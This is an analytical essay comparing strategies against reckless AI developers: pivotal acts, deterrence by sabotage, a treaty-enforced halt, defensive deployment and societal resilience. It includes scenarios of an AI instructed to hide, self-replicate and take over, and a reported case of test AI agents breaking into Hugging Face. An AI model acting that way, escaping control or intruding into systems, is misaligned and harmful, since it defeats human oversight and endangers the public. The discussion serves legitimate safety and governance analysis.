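If some holdout is certain to deploy unless stopped, and no defence can withstand its system, the only way to avoid a catastrophe is to prevent the deployment. Yudkowsky doesn't expect governments to do this. He concludes that the first group with a sufficiently powerful aligned AI must use it to stop every other project while only one or a few groups have such systems.

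### Destroying the world's AI chips

*"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* explains that Yudkowsky deliberately defined the term narrowly, to cover actions that will still make a large positive difference a billion years later. The post argues for keeping that meaning because it's tempting to stretch the term to cover anything helpful. In *AGI Ruin*, the purpose of the act is more specific: to prevent other people from building an unaligned AI that destroys the world. Delaying every reckless project by a month would be useful but not pivotal, since they would all still arrive a month later.

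Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act is an AI that burns all GPUs, the chips that train and run most AI systems. Every pivotal act he knows of is politically unacceptable, so he chose one he could honestly say he doesn't advocate. He calls it a mild overestimate of how powerful an AI a real pivotal act would need. The AI would have to use tiny machines to find chips all over the world, which would make it harder to align than necessary.

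Destroying the chips once wouldn't be enough, either. If chip sales are growing as fast as Epoch AI estimates, factories left intact would replace the whole stock in roughly nine months. The AI would also have to disable the factories and keep anyone from rebuilding them, so a pivotal act looks like the start of permanent control over a technology.

### What the act demands of the AI

Yudkowsky argues that no AI can be both too weak to be dangerous and strong enough for a pivotal act. People can't carry out such an act today without AI, because the developers they would have to stop are about as capable as they are and don't want to be stopped. The AI must therefore do things its builders couldn't have worked out themselves. He grants that a language model that improved public debate would be nice to have, but it wouldn't stop a rival project.

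He also doubts that anyone could build an AI with only the abilities the act requires. An AI that can design machines to destroy chips could also design machines to kill people, just as a system that can drive red cars can drive blue ones. Its builders would therefore be relying on its goals, rather than on limits to its abilities, to keep it safe. Yudkowsky compares such a system to a nuclear reactor core, which stays safe only as long as its designers' precautions keep working.

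The AI could not practise a pivotal act such as burning all GPUs, because people would notice repeated failed attempts. Its developers would have to train it in safe conditions and hope that its good behaviour carried over to a dangerous task it had never performed.

Christiano disagrees about how much developers can test beforehand. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he expects early powerful systems to carry out big engineering projects by combining many smaller tasks, which developers can train and test separately. He also thinks people could check much of what an AI proposes, since checking a solution is usually far easier than finding one. Developers would then have less to take on trust when attempting a pivotal act, although testing the parts of a plan doesn't test how the world would react to the whole.

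Yudkowsky would accept an AI that performed a pivotal act with a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people. He doesn't require it to understand human values perfectly. But he doesn't think researchers are on course to meet even this low standard.

### Why a low tax matters less on this view

Suppose one alignment method adds 1% to the computing power a system needs but works only on systems too weak for a pivotal act. Another requires ten times the computing power, a 900% tax, but works on a system strong enough to carry one out. Commercial developers would adopt the first method, but Yudkowsky's strategy needs the second. A leader with ten times the computing power of its nearest rival could use the second method and still keep level with that rival.

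In Hirshleifer's terms, a pivotal act would turn AI safety from a weakest-link good into a best-shot good. The most reluctant developer's willingness to sacrifice for safety, W, would no longer matter, because one sufficiently good effort would protect everyone.

Delay is the part of the tax that still matters a great deal. The leader has to finish before anyone else can deploy, so

alignment time + time to carry out the act < lead time

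If alignment takes nine months and the pivotal act takes three, a two-year lead leaves a year to spare, but a three-month lead is nine months too short. Yudkowsky gave Ngo a range of three months to two years for how long such systems would take to spread.

Whether the attempt is worth making also depends on how bad things look without it. Let P be the risk of catastrophe if nobody attempts the act and q the chance that the AI performing it causes a catastrophe itself. If it doesn't, the act works with probability e, and otherwise the world is back where it started. The total risk from trying is then

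q + (1 − q)(1 − e)P

Suppose e is 50%. In the simple model with no alignment tax, P was 18% with twenty developers and 87% with 200. With twenty developers, trying lowers the risk only if q is below about 10%, but with 200 it does so for any q below 77%. An attempt with q between those thresholds would therefore raise the risk with twenty developers and lower it with 200. The thresholds don't account for any war or deaths the act might cause along the way.

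The group considering the act has to estimate P and q for itself. If several groups could act, the one most frightened of the others and most confident in its own AI will act first. This is the unilateralist's curse again, but here the danger comes from the groups trying to prevent a catastrophe.

### Herd's argument about obedient AI

Seth Herd, an alignment researcher, reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that anyone builds an unaligned system. In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024), he predicts that the first AI systems able to improve themselves will follow their owners' orders. He thinks obedience is easier to build than good values, leaves more room to correct mistakes, and appeals to the people who run AI projects because they tend to like power.

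Herd expects AI to improve fairly gradually, so these first systems couldn't build chip-destroying machines. They would have to hack into rival projects and then monitor everyone to prevent new ones. The attempt might fail or start a nuclear war, and the people in charge might not dare to try.

If those who could stop other projects hold back, more and more groups will acquire an AI that can improve itself. Sooner or later, someone will tell theirs to hide, build self-replicating factories, grow more intelligent and take over. The factories could be underground, or far from Earth if necessary. Herd compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma with many players and only one round. Whoever attacks first probably wins, and the losers can't retaliate. Decent people hesitate to risk mass destruction, so the least scrupulous group tends to strike first.

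This is a prisoner's dilemma only for groups that would rather conquer than live in peace, but fear of being attacked can lead other groups to strike first too. Suppose a group values lasting peace at 1, being conquered at 0 and its own bloody victory at 0.5, and a first strike succeeds 80% of the time. Striking is then worth 0.4, so the group strikes only if it thinks the chance of peace is below 40%. If each other group has a 10% chance of being ruthless enough to attack, the chance that none does is 66% when there are five groups in all and 39% when there are ten. Because 39% is below the 40% threshold, even a group that prefers peace has a reason to strike first when there are ten groups.

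The numbers are invented, but the pattern fits Herd's view that a few powerful AI systems under different governments might coexist for a while, though not indefinitely. He notes that the world has so far survived nuclear weapons with only nine countries having them.

Every AI in this story does what its owner wants, so an alignment tax of zero wouldn't help.

A commenter objected that Herd can't consistently claim both that the first group to attack wins and that a pivotal act is too hard. The commenter argued that to win, the attacker would have to stop new AI systems from appearing and displacing it, which would itself be a pivotal act.

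Herd accepted that the same abilities make both possible, but replied that a feasible act can still be difficult and bloody. Careful people might delay it until it would be even bloodier, and the worst actor might be the one who carries it out. This seems right, since an attack that kills ten million people is an option for a tyrant but not for most AI companies. But the commenter's point shifts the question from whether anyone can stop the other projects to whether someone decent will be willing to do so while it can still be done fairly peacefully.

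After the discussion, Herd decided that the first groups with such systems would probably attempt a pivotal act, even a risky one, because the danger would be so obvious to them. He hopes they will act together to declare a global moratorium, use their AI to enforce it with as little violence as possible, and share the benefits widely enough for other governments to accept it.

### Critch on planning to attack competitors

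In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), the AI researcher Andrew Critch argues that planning to shut down other projects by force does harm long before anyone can do it. He uses “force” to mean violating, or threatening to violate, property or the norms of public communication. Examples include hacking competitors, sending small robots to destroy their hardware, and running automated media campaigns against them.

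A company that plans a pivotal act has to hire people who will tolerate being at odds with the rest of the world. Other institutions won't want to work with it. As the company grows, its own staff will start to suspect one another of disloyalty. If the company does get a powerful AI, it will feel pressure to use the AI before a competitor can shut it down or put up a defence.

Employees move between companies, so rivals will hear about the plan. They may fear losing control over the future, or even fear for their physical safety, and so race harder. In the simple model, this raises r, the chance that each developer deploys unsafely. If r rises from 2% to 3% for twenty developers, with d still at 50%, the risk of catastrophe rises from 18% to 26%. The plan would then need about a 30% chance of success to offset this increase, even if success carried no risk of its own.

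Critch also finds a gap in the reasoning. He agrees that powerful AI could cause extinction and that, if the world lets other projects continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe system, but he doesn't think it follows that the first group has to attack them. It could instead show influential outsiders what its AI can do and help them regulate everyone. Critch wants humanity to develop ways of destroying AI hardware in an emergency, such as electromagnetic pulses from non-nuclear devices, but he doesn't want AI companies to do the planning.

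Some readers replied that supporters of pivotal acts have considered this option and think it will fail. Saying that a job belongs to the United Nations doesn't help someone who can't persuade the United Nations to care, and one reader remarked that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan. Another suggested that any strategy needs some mixture of technical and political ability, and that a group with less of one needs more of the other. Critch liked this framing.

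Outsiders seem easier to persuade than they were in 2022. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports on bills in the United States and Britain that would ban AI far more capable than people. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, the campaigner Andrea Miotti (2026) urges governments to pass such bans "instead of waiting for another warning shot". In September, world leaders at the UN called for reining in the race to superintelligence. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed this on behalf of the Future of Life Institute but said the situation needed practical solutions. This favours Critch's view that evidence can bring in outside help. But bills and speeches don't stop any project by themselves, so they don't yet show that the help will arrive in time.

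### Christiano on power over every state

Christiano doesn't think any single act has to be decisive. He thinks searching for one leads to unrealistic ideas of what AI laboratories should do.

Christiano also points out that an AI company able to carry out a pivotal act, such as restricting powerful computers everywhere against the wishes of governments, could use the same power to impose any world order it liked. Governments would correctly see it as a threat to their existence. He thinks Yudkowsky greatly underestimates how strongly they would respond and how hard it would be for a developer to take over the world in secret.

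Christiano thinks traditional policy work is more promising. He accepts that an agreement not to build powerful AI would be a historically unusual success, and that countries have often failed at such coordination even when the stakes were clear and the temptation to cheat was smaller. The response to covid made him less confident that people rise to such challenges. But he puts the chance of success well above the chance Yudkowsky gives humanity of surviving. If Yudkowsky gave humanity a 1% chance of survival and policy a 5% chance of working, he would have little reason to prefer the plan that also requires building an extremely dangerous AI.

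Yudkowsky answers that an agreement would at most delay the danger unless progress in both hardware and software stopped completely worldwide. That condition is demanding, but governments could at least try to meet it.

Other critics think the concept of a pivotal act is misleading because it draws a sharp line between acts that save the world and everything else, which encourages people to look for heroic solutions. Engineers make a nuclear power station safe by adding protection at many points, rarely by one dramatic intervention. Defenders reply that several vague, helpful-sounding plans may still not add up to safety, so planners should have to say when and how the danger ends. That is a fair demand, but a gradual plan can also meet it if planners specify how much risk each part removes.

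### Versions carried out by governments

Governments have armies, legal authority at home and established ways of negotiating with each other. They also wouldn't have to wait for a powerful aligned AI before trying to stop other projects.

| | A company's pivotal act | Deterrence by sabotage | International halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | The first group with a powerful aligned AI | Rival great powers | A coalition led by the United States and China |
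| What they must detect | Every project able to build a dangerous system | A rival's attempt to gain AI dominance, early enough to stop it | Hidden chips, large training runs and forbidden research |
| How they stop a holdout | Hacking, or destroying its chips | Threats, then cyberattacks, then strikes on data centres | Inspections and sanctions, then sabotage, seizure or strikes |
| If they misjudge the threat | Nobody is strong enough to correct them | The other side may retaliate | A council reviews the action afterwards |

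### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose the second of these in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang is now Meta's AI chief. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds, and knowing this should deter every state from trying.

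*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes how the sabotage could escalate from cyberattacks and tampering with models to the destruction of data centres or chip supply chains. Ideally, no state would have to go that far, because the threat would lead governments to police their own developers. A rival has reason to sabotage a project whether it fears the project will succeed or fears its builders will lose control of it. Unlike a company's pivotal act, MAIM leaves nobody in charge of the world, since each state stays vulnerable to the others.

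This depends on there being some level of AI progress that rivals can both detect and interrupt in time to prevent smarter-than-human systems, according to *Refining MAIM* by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that observing a rival's progress reliably is harder than the proposal suggests. A satellite can find a data centre but can't show what the chips are computing or whether a researcher has just found a much better algorithm.

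Detection errors could do great harm. Suppose a rival has 100 large data centres and one of them houses a forbidden project. If spies correctly flag 95% of forbidden projects but also flag 5% of innocent data centres, they will on average flag about six sites, and each flagged site has only a 16% chance of being the real one. If a second, independent check of the same quality also flagged a site, that chance would rise to 78%. An inspection could provide that check, but deterrence does not rest on a treaty, so the suspected country has no duty to let inspectors in.

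The victim of a mistaken strike would see it as an unprovoked attack. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* answers such worries by arguing that the race to superintelligence creates the instability, whether or not anyone adopts MAIM, because no great power would willingly let a rival turn a lead in AI into permanent dominance. States may therefore be better off agreeing on red lines and on measures to prevent accidents than pretending nobody would use sabotage.

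This is a reasonable case for how two governments should manage a danger they already face, but it's less convincing as a way to stop holdouts in general. Deterrence only works on someone who believes the threat and has something to lose. Hendrycks and his co-authors don't expect it to work on terrorists and other rogue actors, so they rely on keeping chips and dangerous models away from those groups. A government might also fail to notice a careless company within its own borders, or might not see the company's work as a bid for dominance.

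Sabotage also tends to delay a project rather than end it. The United States and Israel reportedly used the Stuxnet computer worm to destroy many of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010, but Iran's nuclear program continued, and both countries bombed its facilities in June 2025. A fifteen-year delay to an AI project might be long enough to solve alignment. But AI projects rely partly on software that their owners can copy and store elsewhere, so a cyberattack on one would probably cause a much shorter delay.

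### A halt enforced by treaty

*Superintelligence Strategy* is sceptical of a moratorium because armed forces want the abilities it would ban and each side would suspect the other of working in secret. MIRI's researchers try to address that suspicion through verification. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a full treaty that would last until researchers have solved alignment and governments have dealt with other dangers such as misuse, which could take decades.

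They argue that a narrower halt wouldn't last. If the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but didn't enforce the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

The treaty would forbid training runs above 10^24 operations, about a twentieth of outside researchers' estimate for GPT-4. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring. People could keep using existing models but could train them further only with up to 10^23 operations. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s running at 40% of their top speed would take about five years to perform 10^24 operations, so a small unmonitored cluster would be of little use to a holdout.

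Better algorithms would steadily weaken these limits, so Scher and colleagues also propose banning research that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify, such as methods for training on scattered chips.

A ban on research is harder to verify than a limit on chips, which inspectors can count. The draft relies on there being few people to watch, roughly 5,000 researchers at the top AI companies. It provides for interviews, intelligence gathering, and asylum for whistleblowers. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) studies how to check compliance with a research ban, but deliberately leaves open which research the ban should cover. The research ban may be the weakest part of the proposal, since a handful of people working on a new kind of AI with ordinary computers would be very hard to find.

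A member that suspects another of cheating can ask for clarification, which is due within five days, or for an inspection. If the treaty's Executive Council calls for an inspection, the suspected country has to give inspectors access within 24 hours. The council can require a violator to give up chips and can call for sanctions.

If members have credible evidence that anyone, inside or outside the treaty, is trying to build superintelligence, they may hack the project, seize its chips or bomb its facilities. The draft calls these Protective Actions and treats them as a last resort. They must be proportionate, and the attacker must publicly explain what it is targeting and when it will stop. It may not use the action to annex territory or change a government. Other members agree not to retaliate. Yudkowsky proposed something similar in 2023, when he wrote in *Time* that countries in a moratorium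 should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

The council reviews every Protective Action afterwards and can respond if it finds one unjustified. But its first two members are the United States and China, and its decisions require consensus. The draft rules would therefore let the United States block a finding that its airstrike was unnecessary, or let China block an inspection of its data centre. Each superpower would run its own intelligence effort, which would partly make up for blocked inspections. A smaller country that suffered a mistaken attack would have much less protection. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq over weapons programmes that turned out not to exist, even though inspectors had been working there for months.

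Any country can leave the treaty with twelve months' notice, but it must first hand over or disable its large clusters, and it remains subject to Protective Actions. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built a bomb despite sanctions, so Scher and colleagues suggest that negotiators might want something stronger. One option is to build switches into the chips so that the United States and China could permanently shut off each other's clusters.

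A long halt also has to work every year. If a secret project has a 2% chance of succeeding each year, the chance that one does within thirty years is about 45%. The halt is still worthwhile if researchers make enough progress during it, when they can only train small models and study existing ones. Scher and colleagues accept that leaders may one day have to weigh the danger of a secret project against the danger of ending the treaty and building superintelligence themselves.

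According to the November 2025 draft, its terms would be technically sufficient if countries adopted them at once. It warns that a halt has to come before anyone trains a system that can cause a catastrophe just by running, because after that governments would have to control the use of models as well as their training. A year later, released models can break into a hardened test network without help. This is well short of catastrophe, but a treaty signed now would probably need stricter rules on existing models than the draft contains.

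Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for a full halt doesn't exist. In November, Presidents Trump and Xi couldn't even settle their dispute over chip sales. The draft therefore includes a path of smaller steps, which starts with building confidence between the two governments. They could begin by setting up a hotline for AI emergencies and telling each other where their large data centres are.

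## Defensive deployment and resilience as alternatives to a pivotal act

People who favour a pivotal act or an enforced halt want to stop every holdout before it deploys. In 2022, Holden Karnofsky proposed a less drastic strategy that can succeed even if some holdouts deploy. He hopes that cautious actors, the companies and governments that take the risk of misaligned AI very seriously, will together always be strong enough to contain incautious ones. They could prevent a reckless developer from deploying an unaligned system, or keep that system from causing a catastrophe once it's running.

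### Karnofsky's six kinds of action

| Kind of action | Examples | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Building systems with limited aims, having AI systems check one another | Time before a rival deploys |
| Threat assessment | Testing models for hidden aims, training one to misbehave as a demonstration | Access to powerful models |
| Avoiding races | Agreements, mergers, companies holding shares in one another | Shared belief in the danger, permission under antitrust law |
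| Selective information sharing | Publishing safety methods while guarding model weights | Strong security, knowing who is careful |
| Global monitoring | Voluntary safety tests that later become regulations and treaties | Tests that reveal danger, governments willing to act |
| Defensive deployment | Releasing safe AI that fixes software flaws and competes with dangerous systems | A safe system about as capable as the holdout's |

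Karnofsky illustrates the strategy with an imaginary company, Magma, which expects to be able to build transformative AI within a year. It has between six months and two years before anyone else is likely to deploy something comparable. An international agency monitors other projects and can press governments to stop them. Karnofsky assumes that Magma and the agency mean well and trust each other, and he admits this setup is optimistic.

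At first, Magma uses its lead mainly to work on alignment and security. Once it has a powerful, reliably aligned system, it uses that system to find software flaws, look for signs of unaligned AI and align the next, stronger system. It also sells products that reduce how much money dangerous systems can earn. The agency can then require other companies to do as well on alignment tests as they would using Magma's best methods. It might also restrict Magma's products to countries that accept monitoring.

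Suppose Magma has a twelve-month lead and alignment takes seven months, which leaves five for defensive deployment. An agreement with its closest rival that added six months to the lead would more than double the time for defence. A method that cut alignment work from seven months to one would have roughly the same effect. But if thieves copy the model's weights in the third month, most of the lead disappears, and the thieves have a system that Magma hasn't finished aligning.

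If threat assessment produces a convincing demonstration of danger, it might persuade rivals to slow down and governments to start monitoring, but it might also persuade them that powerful AI is close and worth racing for. Karnofsky warns that evidence of how dangerous a system is will often overlap with evidence of how powerful it is, so Magma would have to decide case by case whom to tell.

Karnofsky prefers defensive deployment to coercion, but he doesn't think it is sure to work. Alignment methods may stop working on more capable systems, or reckless developers may spend more and pull ahead. Dangerous systems might also do catastrophic damage even if safe ones have several times their resources. If cautious actors can't contain a dangerous project in other ways, Karnofsky would have the agency ask governments to suppress it, with military threats or cyberattacks if necessary.

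### Staying ahead without causing the disaster

Magma can cause a catastrophe by deploying an unaligned system, which Karnofsky calls action risk. If it holds back, a less careful developer may deploy one instead, which he calls inaction risk. Each month of further testing reduces the action risk but uses up some of Magma's lead over other developers.

A defensive deployment involves the same trade-off as a pivotal act. If it halves d, the chance that an unsafe system causes a catastrophe, the 18% risk from twenty developers with no alignment tax falls to 9.5%. The deployment is then worthwhile only if its own chance of causing a catastrophe is less than roughly 10%.

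Several careful developers may reason this way at once. Suppose it takes three of them to halve d, and each accepts a 5% risk of causing a catastrophe. The total risk is then 22%, higher than if none had deployed, even though each stayed well below the threshold. Karnofsky also expects developers to be biased towards believing their own systems are safer than other people's, so he wants a high bar for taking such risks.

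Anthropic faced this tension when it dropped its promise to pause in February 2026. GovAI names Karnofsky as a leader of the work on the new policy. According to the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky thinks the earlier strategy of specific commitments was a mistake and prefers goals that the company aspires to meet. Anthropic made the change partly because the old policy discouraged it from declaring that a model had reached a dangerous threshold, since doing so would have triggered very burdensome safeguards or even a pause. This is a problem for threat assessment in general. A company is more likely to report a danger honestly if the required response is less burdensome, which is another reason to want a low alignment tax.

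The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no AI company can slow down alone without regulation, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. If they're right, governments need to start monitoring before the most dangerous systems arrive, because companies won't be able to avoid a race by themselves. Outsiders would also need a way to check what a leading company does with its lead, because a company that only wants to win can give the same reasons for staying ahead as one that plans to use its lead for safety.

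### Avoiding, defending against and remedying harm

Karnofsky's strategy works best while careful developers are ahead and dangerous capabilities remain scarce. Bernardi and colleagues ask what society can do after a capability has spread. They divide the path to harm into five stages: someone develops a capability, others get access to it, someone uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and further damage follows.

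Alignment, licensing and limits on access act on the first two stages. Bernardi and colleagues use the term "adaptation" for measures at the later stages. Society can avoid dangerous uses, defend against them to reduce the initial harm, or remedy the damage afterwards. Adaptation is useful against a holdout because it doesn't require the developer's cooperation.

One example is a small terrorist group that uses AI to attack critical infrastructure such as a power grid. Such a group may be more willing than a government to cause a blackout because it has less to fear from retaliation.

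To prevent the attack, countries could agree to help one another trace and prosecute cyberterrorists. Grid operators could also search for intruders already waiting inside their networks. Removing them works even against attackers who don't fear punishment and so wouldn't be deterred by prosecution.

Operators could defend against an attempted attack by using AI to find and fix flaws, and by warning other companies when one is attacked. If the power fails anyway, backup power keeps hospitals running, engineers who have practised restarting the grid can restore it sooner, and compensation spreads the cost.

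Suppose, with invented figures, that attackers would try to cause a blackout 40 times a year, a quarter of the attempts would succeed, and each blackout would kill 50 people. That is 500 deaths a year. Halving the number of attempts, the chance of success and the deaths per blackout would reduce the total to about 63. Because the effects of the measures multiply, no single one has to work very well.

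### Using the time before a capability spreads

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, also doubts that governments can keep dangerous capabilities scarce. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she recommends making the most of "adaptation buffers" as a more realistic and less authoritarian strategy. An adaptation buffer is the time between when a capability is first demonstrated and when it becomes widely accessible (The Cognitive Revolution, *Helen Toner*).

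A developer's lead gives the rest of society time to prepare only if the developer tells someone what its AI can do. According to *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025), protection depends on the time between a leading company's disclosure of a capability to governments and the capability's spread to malicious or irresponsible actors. If a capability takes seven months to spread and the company uses it privately for four months before telling anyone, outsiders have three months to prepare. AI that speeds up AI research could shorten that time further.

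Some defences take far longer to put in place than any likely buffer would last. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) gives the example of America's new class of nuclear missile submarines. Builders formally began work on the first in 2020 and expect to finish it in 2031, and the class will serve until late in the century. If AI revealed a weakness in the design, a few months' warning would not give the navy time to replace it.

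Organisations can be slow to deploy defences even when the technology is ready. *Offense Scales with Compute. Defense Scales with Committees* (Ellis, 2026) argues that an attacker's AI can try thousands of targets without asking anyone, while defenders need a budget, a risk assessment and a committee's approval. Ellis describes an airport computer that still runs Windows XP because nobody has updated the software that depends on it.

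Bernardi and colleagues define resilience as society's capacity to keep adapting. People have to identify a risk, choose a response, carry it out, check whether it worked, and then start again. Knowing what to do isn't enough. Society took decades to act against smoking after the harm was widely understood.

Money for this work is growing, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls current efforts "uneven and largely untested". Woollaston (2026), in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*, reports that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to what it calls societal resilience. It's hard to tell whether a country is becoming more resilient. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes choosing the outcome to protect first, then finding indicators of the capacities that should influence it. In the blackout example, the outcome might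 be deaths, and an indicator might be the number of hospitals with working backup power.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's case for resilience

In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI policy should centre on resilience. They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, because businesses and governments take time to reorganise around a new technology. They regard catastrophic misalignment as a speculative risk, meaning that further research might show the risk to be zero.

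Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that developers can prevent misuse by aligning models, because a model often lacks the context that makes a request harmful. An attacker can ask for a persuasive email without revealing that it's part of a fraud. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training protect the victim whatever model the attacker used. Narayanan and Kapoor think the main defences against unaligned AI should also lie outside the model, and that many defences would work against both misuse and unaligned AI.

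They oppose limiting how many people can obtain powerful AI. Such limits are hard to enforce as training gets cheaper, and they make society depend on a few models. If everyone uses the same model, one flaw exposes them all, as happened when worms spread through Windows computers in the 2000s. If the limits fail because someone steals a model, a society that relied on them may have few other defences. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* adds that nuclear nonproliferation took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, even though the need for enriched uranium created a physical bottleneck.

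Narayanan and Kapoor sort resilience measures by how much each depends on their view that AI is a normal technology. They think some would help whether or not that view is right, including early-warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. Others, such as encouraging open-weight models and dividing authority among several regulators, would help if it is right but might make a superintelligent system harder to control. They recommend pursuing this second group cautiously and being ready to change course.

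That advice suits regulation better than open-weight models, because a government can merge its regulators again but nobody can recall a published model. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) is more cautious about open-weight AI, arguing that preparing society must "reinforce, not replace" efforts to govern the technology at its source.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) updated this position in November in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call advanced AI transformative, expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, and want early warning of AI that automates AI research. They still think human and organisational change will set the pace of AI's effects. Because they expect highly capable models to stay widely available, they want a broad portfolio of defences that goes beyond alignment and nonproliferation, and they call resilience its most neglected part. In terms of the simple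 model, they expect N to be large and want to lower d.

Organisations' slowness to adopt AI may be a weakness of this strategy as well as a reason for it. It delays both the useful effects of AI and the defences, while a holdout's system doesn't have to wait for anyone to adopt it. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2025 that people would notice a dangerous system's behaviour in minor tasks before trusting it with important ones. But the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were still being tested, and nobody had trusted them with anything outside the test.

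Kapoor and his co-authors also see a growing gap between how well AI does on tasks with easily checked results and how well it does on open-ended ones. It is easy to check whether a network break-in succeeded, whereas persuading thousands of companies to improve their security is open-ended. If the gap lasts, AI may help attackers before it helps institutions adapt. But the same gap would hinder an AI trying to take over a society, since that also requires a lot of open-ended judgement.

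### Failures that nobody survives

The main objection to relying on resilience against a holdout is that people can learn from a disaster only if enough of society survives it.

Suppose society faces ten serious incidents, and after each one people learn enough to halve the chance that the next is unsurvivable. If the chance starts at 1%, the total risk over all ten is about 2%. If it starts at 20%, the total is about 35%, and more than half of that comes from the first incident, before anyone has learned anything. Learning quickly is very valuable when the starting risk is low, but comes too late to help much when it is high.

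Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that resilience includes preparation, since they want society to reduce the chance that a shock, such as the theft of a powerful model, causes harm at all. Bernardi and colleagues also include measures that avoid or block an attack. The objection is therefore strongest against remedies and learning from experience. It is weaker against defences built in advance, but the people building them have to know what to prepare for, and one serious gap might be enough for an attack to succeed.

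Bernardi and colleagues accept that some damage may be permanent if a harmful process goes unchecked even briefly. In one of their examples, institutions gradually hand important decisions to AI systems because the systems seem more efficient. They propose that government agencies remove harmful systems from power, which can work only while the agencies can still overrule those systems.

Society may also be getting less resilient as it adopts AI. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) warns that AI is becoming integral to American critical infrastructure faster than people can guard against the risks. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) describes how people can make society vulnerable by giving advanced AI broad permissions in high-stakes settings. Defensive deployment might add to this problem. An AI that protects a power grid needs access to the grid, so if its developers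 wrongly believe it is aligned, they have put an unaligned system where it can do serious harm.

### What further tax reduction buys

We can use the simple model, P = 1 − (1 − rd)^N, to compare a lower tax with better defences. Each developer's chance of deploying unsafely, r, is again the sum of s, which depends on the tax, and m, which doesn't. The table assumes twenty developers, with r starting at 12% and d at 50%. All the numbers are invented.

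| Change | Most refusals depend on cost (s = 10%, m = 2%) | Most refusals don't (s = 2%, m = 10%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 71% |
| Remove the tax | 18% | 64% |
| Make defence ten times better | 11% | 11% |
| Both | 2% | 10% |

When most refusals are due to cost, removing the alignment tax reduces the risk nearly as much as a tenfold improvement in defence. Removing it after defences have improved still cuts the risk from 11% to 2%. When most refusals are due to malice or ideology, removing the tax barely changes the risk, while better defence helps as much as it does in the first case.

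Each further cut in the tax reduces the risk by less. Suppose s falls in proportion to the tax. In the first column, halving the tax four times lowers the risk from 71% to 51%, 37%, 28% and 23%. No further cut can bring it below 18%, because m stays the same. If the tax is already very low, a researcher who could work equally well on lowering it further or on improving defences would probably do more good on defences.

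The choice also depends on how hard each improvement is to make. Halving the tax reduces the risk as much as cutting d by 42% in the first column, but by only 8% in the second. A new training method that halves the tax might take a small team a year. Cutting d by 42% might mean replacing old software, screening DNA orders and refitting buildings all over the world. Tax reduction could therefore be the better choice even if a fair number of holdouts would not adopt safety measures however low the tax.

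The table leaves out some indirect benefits of a low tax. If aligned AI is cheap and capable, hospitals, software maintainers and small countries can afford to use it for defence. If removing the tax also lowers d from 50% to 40% for this reason, the risk in the second column falls to 56% instead of 64%, even though few of the holdouts have changed their minds. Defenders still have to receive the aligned systems and install what they produce, and Project Glasswing's backlog of unfixed flaws suggests this can be slow.

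A low tax also makes safety rules easier to enforce, as affordable substitutes did for the ban on CFCs. If there are 200 developers and r is 12%, a regulator can expect 24 of them to deploy unsafely. If removing the tax lowers r to 2%, it can expect four. Inspectors who have time to stop five developers would miss most of the 24 but could stop all four.

### Positions and strategies

People's views about holdouts, the spread of dangerous capabilities and the strength of defences lead them to different strategies.

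| Position | Holdouts | Spread of capability | Defence | Strategy | Role of a low tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Someone will deploy | Several developers soon after the first | Fails against a powerful unaligned system | Pivotal act | Small, except for saving time |
| Scher and colleagues | Some will try to cheat | A halt can hold it back, perhaps for decades | Not reliable enough | Treaty enforced by inspections and, if necessary, force | Helps make it safe to end the halt |
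| Supporters of compute governance | Some won't respond to persuasion | Chip controls can delay it | Needs the extra time | Limit access to large computing clusters | Makes licence conditions cheaper to meet |
| Aschenbrenner | Few, because society will demand safety | Less important if developers invest in alignment | Not the main protection | Let self-interest and public pressure spread safe practice | Central |
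| Christiano | Probably a minority | Gradual | Can work if aligned AI is competitive | Competitive alignment, with laws and treaties as threats grow | Essential, because it keeps the majority strong |
| Karnofsky | Some developers will be incautious | Careful developers may have a lead | May work while they stay ahead | Six kinds of action, with coercion in reserve | Saves lead time and helps others adopt alignment |
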